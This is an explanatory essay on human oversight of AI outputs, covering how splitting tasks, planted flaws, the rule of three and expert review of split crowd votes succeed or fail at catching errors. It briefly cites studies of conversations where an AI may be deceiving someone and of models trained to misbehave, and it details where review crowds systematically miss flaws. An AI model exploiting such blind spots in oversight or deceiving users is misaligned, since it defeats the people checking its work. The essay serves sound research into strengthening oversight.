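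The 98% is also an average, and a flaw that remains at the final check is probably in one of the harder steps. If only 30% of people would notice it, a crowd of nine catches it about 10% of the time, and correct verdicts on the other 19 steps don't help.

### What splitting misses

A plan for a new tram line could pass all 20 checks and still be bad. The passenger forecast might assume a fare of $2 while the revenue forecast assumes $3, and each would look reasonable to a crowd that saw only that forecast. The planners might have forgotten the cost of moving the water pipes under the street, in which case no crowd would check it. Or every step might use the same population forecast. If that forecast is 30% too high, each crowd can correctly confirm that its step's calculation is valid even though the result is wrong.

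At one pass mark, Ought's judges let nine false claims through, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations.

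Splitting a question can even produce parts that don't address it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break questions into about nine parts each. People recruited through Prolific answered the parts that the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one set of factual questions but did not change on three sets about deception. For conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model created parts about the surface topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

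Accuracy also rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but people received only 0.5% of those parts, so the model probably did most of the answering. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by almost 42 points. Each of these results is based on about 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes of the changes are rough, but the missing deception question clearly shows how splitting can fail.

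An organiser could ask another crowd to look for missing steps and conflicting assumptions. That crowd would have to understand the whole plan, which splitting the work was meant to make unnecessary.

### Parts that still need judgment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider the high-stakes case of using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe to release. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge them.

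Bowkis and colleagues point out that amplification and debate both assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on every part of a divided task. But one part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about a much larger one. Experts can read everything about the experiment and still disagree. Despite this objection, Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of safety research.

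That reply needs a stronger condition when there are many parts. Suppose people who judge a whole argument are right 70% of the time, whether it is sound or flawed. Now suppose a separate crowd judges each of its 20 steps, a flawed argument has one wrong step, and a single objection is enough to reject the argument. The table shows the results.

| Accuracy on each step | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments rejected | Average of the two |
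|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 94% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 98% | 67% | 99% | 83% |
| 90% | 12% | 99% | 55% |

When people judge each step with 90% accuracy, the steps are much easier to judge than the whole argument, yet splitting does worse than judging the argument directly because it rejects nearly everything. Requiring more objections before rejecting an argument would help only a little, because a sound argument would draw 2.0 objections on average and a flawed one 2.8. Splitting is therefore best suited to steps that people can check almost perfectly, such as whether a quotation appears in its source. It is poorly suited to a long chain of judgment calls.

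Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining the parts. Suppose an AI system is dangerous and each of ten studies has an even chance of failing to show it. If the studies are independent, all ten fail about once in 1,000 cases. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is false, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10%. Ten crowds could each judge one study correctly without anyone noticing that the studies share an assumption.

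Work can also be divided by field of knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. Suppose a question has five options, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. If an AI system picks a wrong option, there is a one-in-four chance that the specialist has ruled out that option. So if specialists rule out the system's answer on 5% of questions, its error rate is about 20%. This method estimates how often the system is wrong but identifies only a quarter of the wrong answers.

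### Planted flaws and the rule of three

Whether or not the work is split, the organiser needs to know how many flaws the crowd misses. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. Airports already measure this rate for their screeners. As Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain.

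To test a crowd that checks machine answers, an organiser can put known flaws into sound answers, mix them with the ordinary work, and count how many the crowd passes. Suppose the crowd catches all 60 planted flaws. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* planted flaws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

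(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, often called the rule of three, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The paper gives the formula for samples of more than 30.

| Planted flaws, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
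|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among 60 would raise the limit from 5% to almost 8%. If 11 people judge each of 60 planted flaws, that is still only 60 tests of the crowd, because the limit depends on the number of items rather than votes. The organiser also needs items known to be sound, because a crowd that rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

### When planted flaws are easier than real ones

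The rule of three applies to real flaws only if they are as easy to catch as the planted ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds by having twelve AI models check descriptions of computer circuits for bugs. The same 42 circuits were used for real bugs, which language models had introduced, and artificial ones, which were made by changing a single operation in correct code. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is surrounded by code that a model wrote to look right.

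People's detection rates also depend heavily on which flaws the researchers choose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The researchers had not noticed this difference in their pilot. An organiser who happened to choose defects like the easiest one would greatly overestimate how well people catch flaws.

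Planted flaws also go out of date as systems improve. Suppose a crowd misses 1% of obvious flaws and 60% of subtle ones, and that all the planted flaws are obvious. If one real flaw in five is subtle, the crowd misses about 13% of real flaws. If a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so that half of its flaws are subtle, the crowd misses about 31%. The miss rate measured on the planted flaws would be 1% in both cases.

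It takes work to plant errors that are harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was so easy for current models that he had to replace it. Many of the new errors were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Together, the systems caught 93 of the new errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak does not know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

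Organisers also need new test questions because, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes, workers can identify them when a small set keeps coming back. Software can make new ones cheaply by altering items with known answers, an approach that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes. But simple automatic changes are likely to produce the kind of flaw that Mahmud's reviewers found easiest. Using a system's own past mistakes is more realistic, although it leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

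Planting flaws can also change how well people search. People miss more flaws when flaws are rare, so a test in which half the items are flawed would make a crowd look better than it is in ordinary work. If the organiser permanently mixes planted flaws into the ordinary work, the crowd should be equally alert to planted and real flaws.

That alertness can be useful in itself. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, when one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in extra displays that always contained a T, and giving feedback on them, helped the students find more of the other Ts without noticeably more false alarms. When students searched for both T and O, the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Planting arithmetic errors might therefore make checkers better at catching arithmetic errors but do little for omissions.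 Hiring a second checker may work just as well. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Sending split votes to experts

An organiser with a few experts could save them for answers the crowd disagrees on. For example, if 11 people judge each answer, an expert could review any answer that at least three of them flag.

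| Share of people who notice the flaw | Caught by majority vote | Sent to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 8% | 69% |
| 10% | Almost never | 9% |

This rule catches many flaws that a majority vote would miss, and the expert can dismiss false alarms. But it doesn't help with flawed answers that people flag no more often than sound ones.

A split vote can also mean that the experts will disagree. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), crowds and six experts labelled short ultrasound clips, and the crowd tended to be divided on the same clips as the experts (a correlation of 0.70). The verdict on such a clip may therefore depend on which expert reviews it.

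The rule can't catch a flaw that the whole crowd accepts. Mahmud asked three AI reviewers for five verdicts on each circuit, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the items. Voting did not improve accuracy, because the reviewers made the same mistakes each time. Forwarding only the split votes would have missed most of those mistakes. Asking people how sure they are would not solve the problem either. In 34 of the 43 cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix a planted defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

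Experts therefore also need to see some answers that the crowd passed without objection. *OMIBench* (2026), a collection of olympiad problems for testing AI systems, used senior reviewers both to settle disagreements and to recheck a random 5% of the items each week without knowing who had labelled them. Unlike planted flaws, a random sample contains the system's real mistakes in their real proportions, but it may contain very few. If one passed answer in 200 is flawed, an expert who reads 50 has about a 22% chance of seeing a flawed one. For a 95% chance, the expert would have to read about 600.
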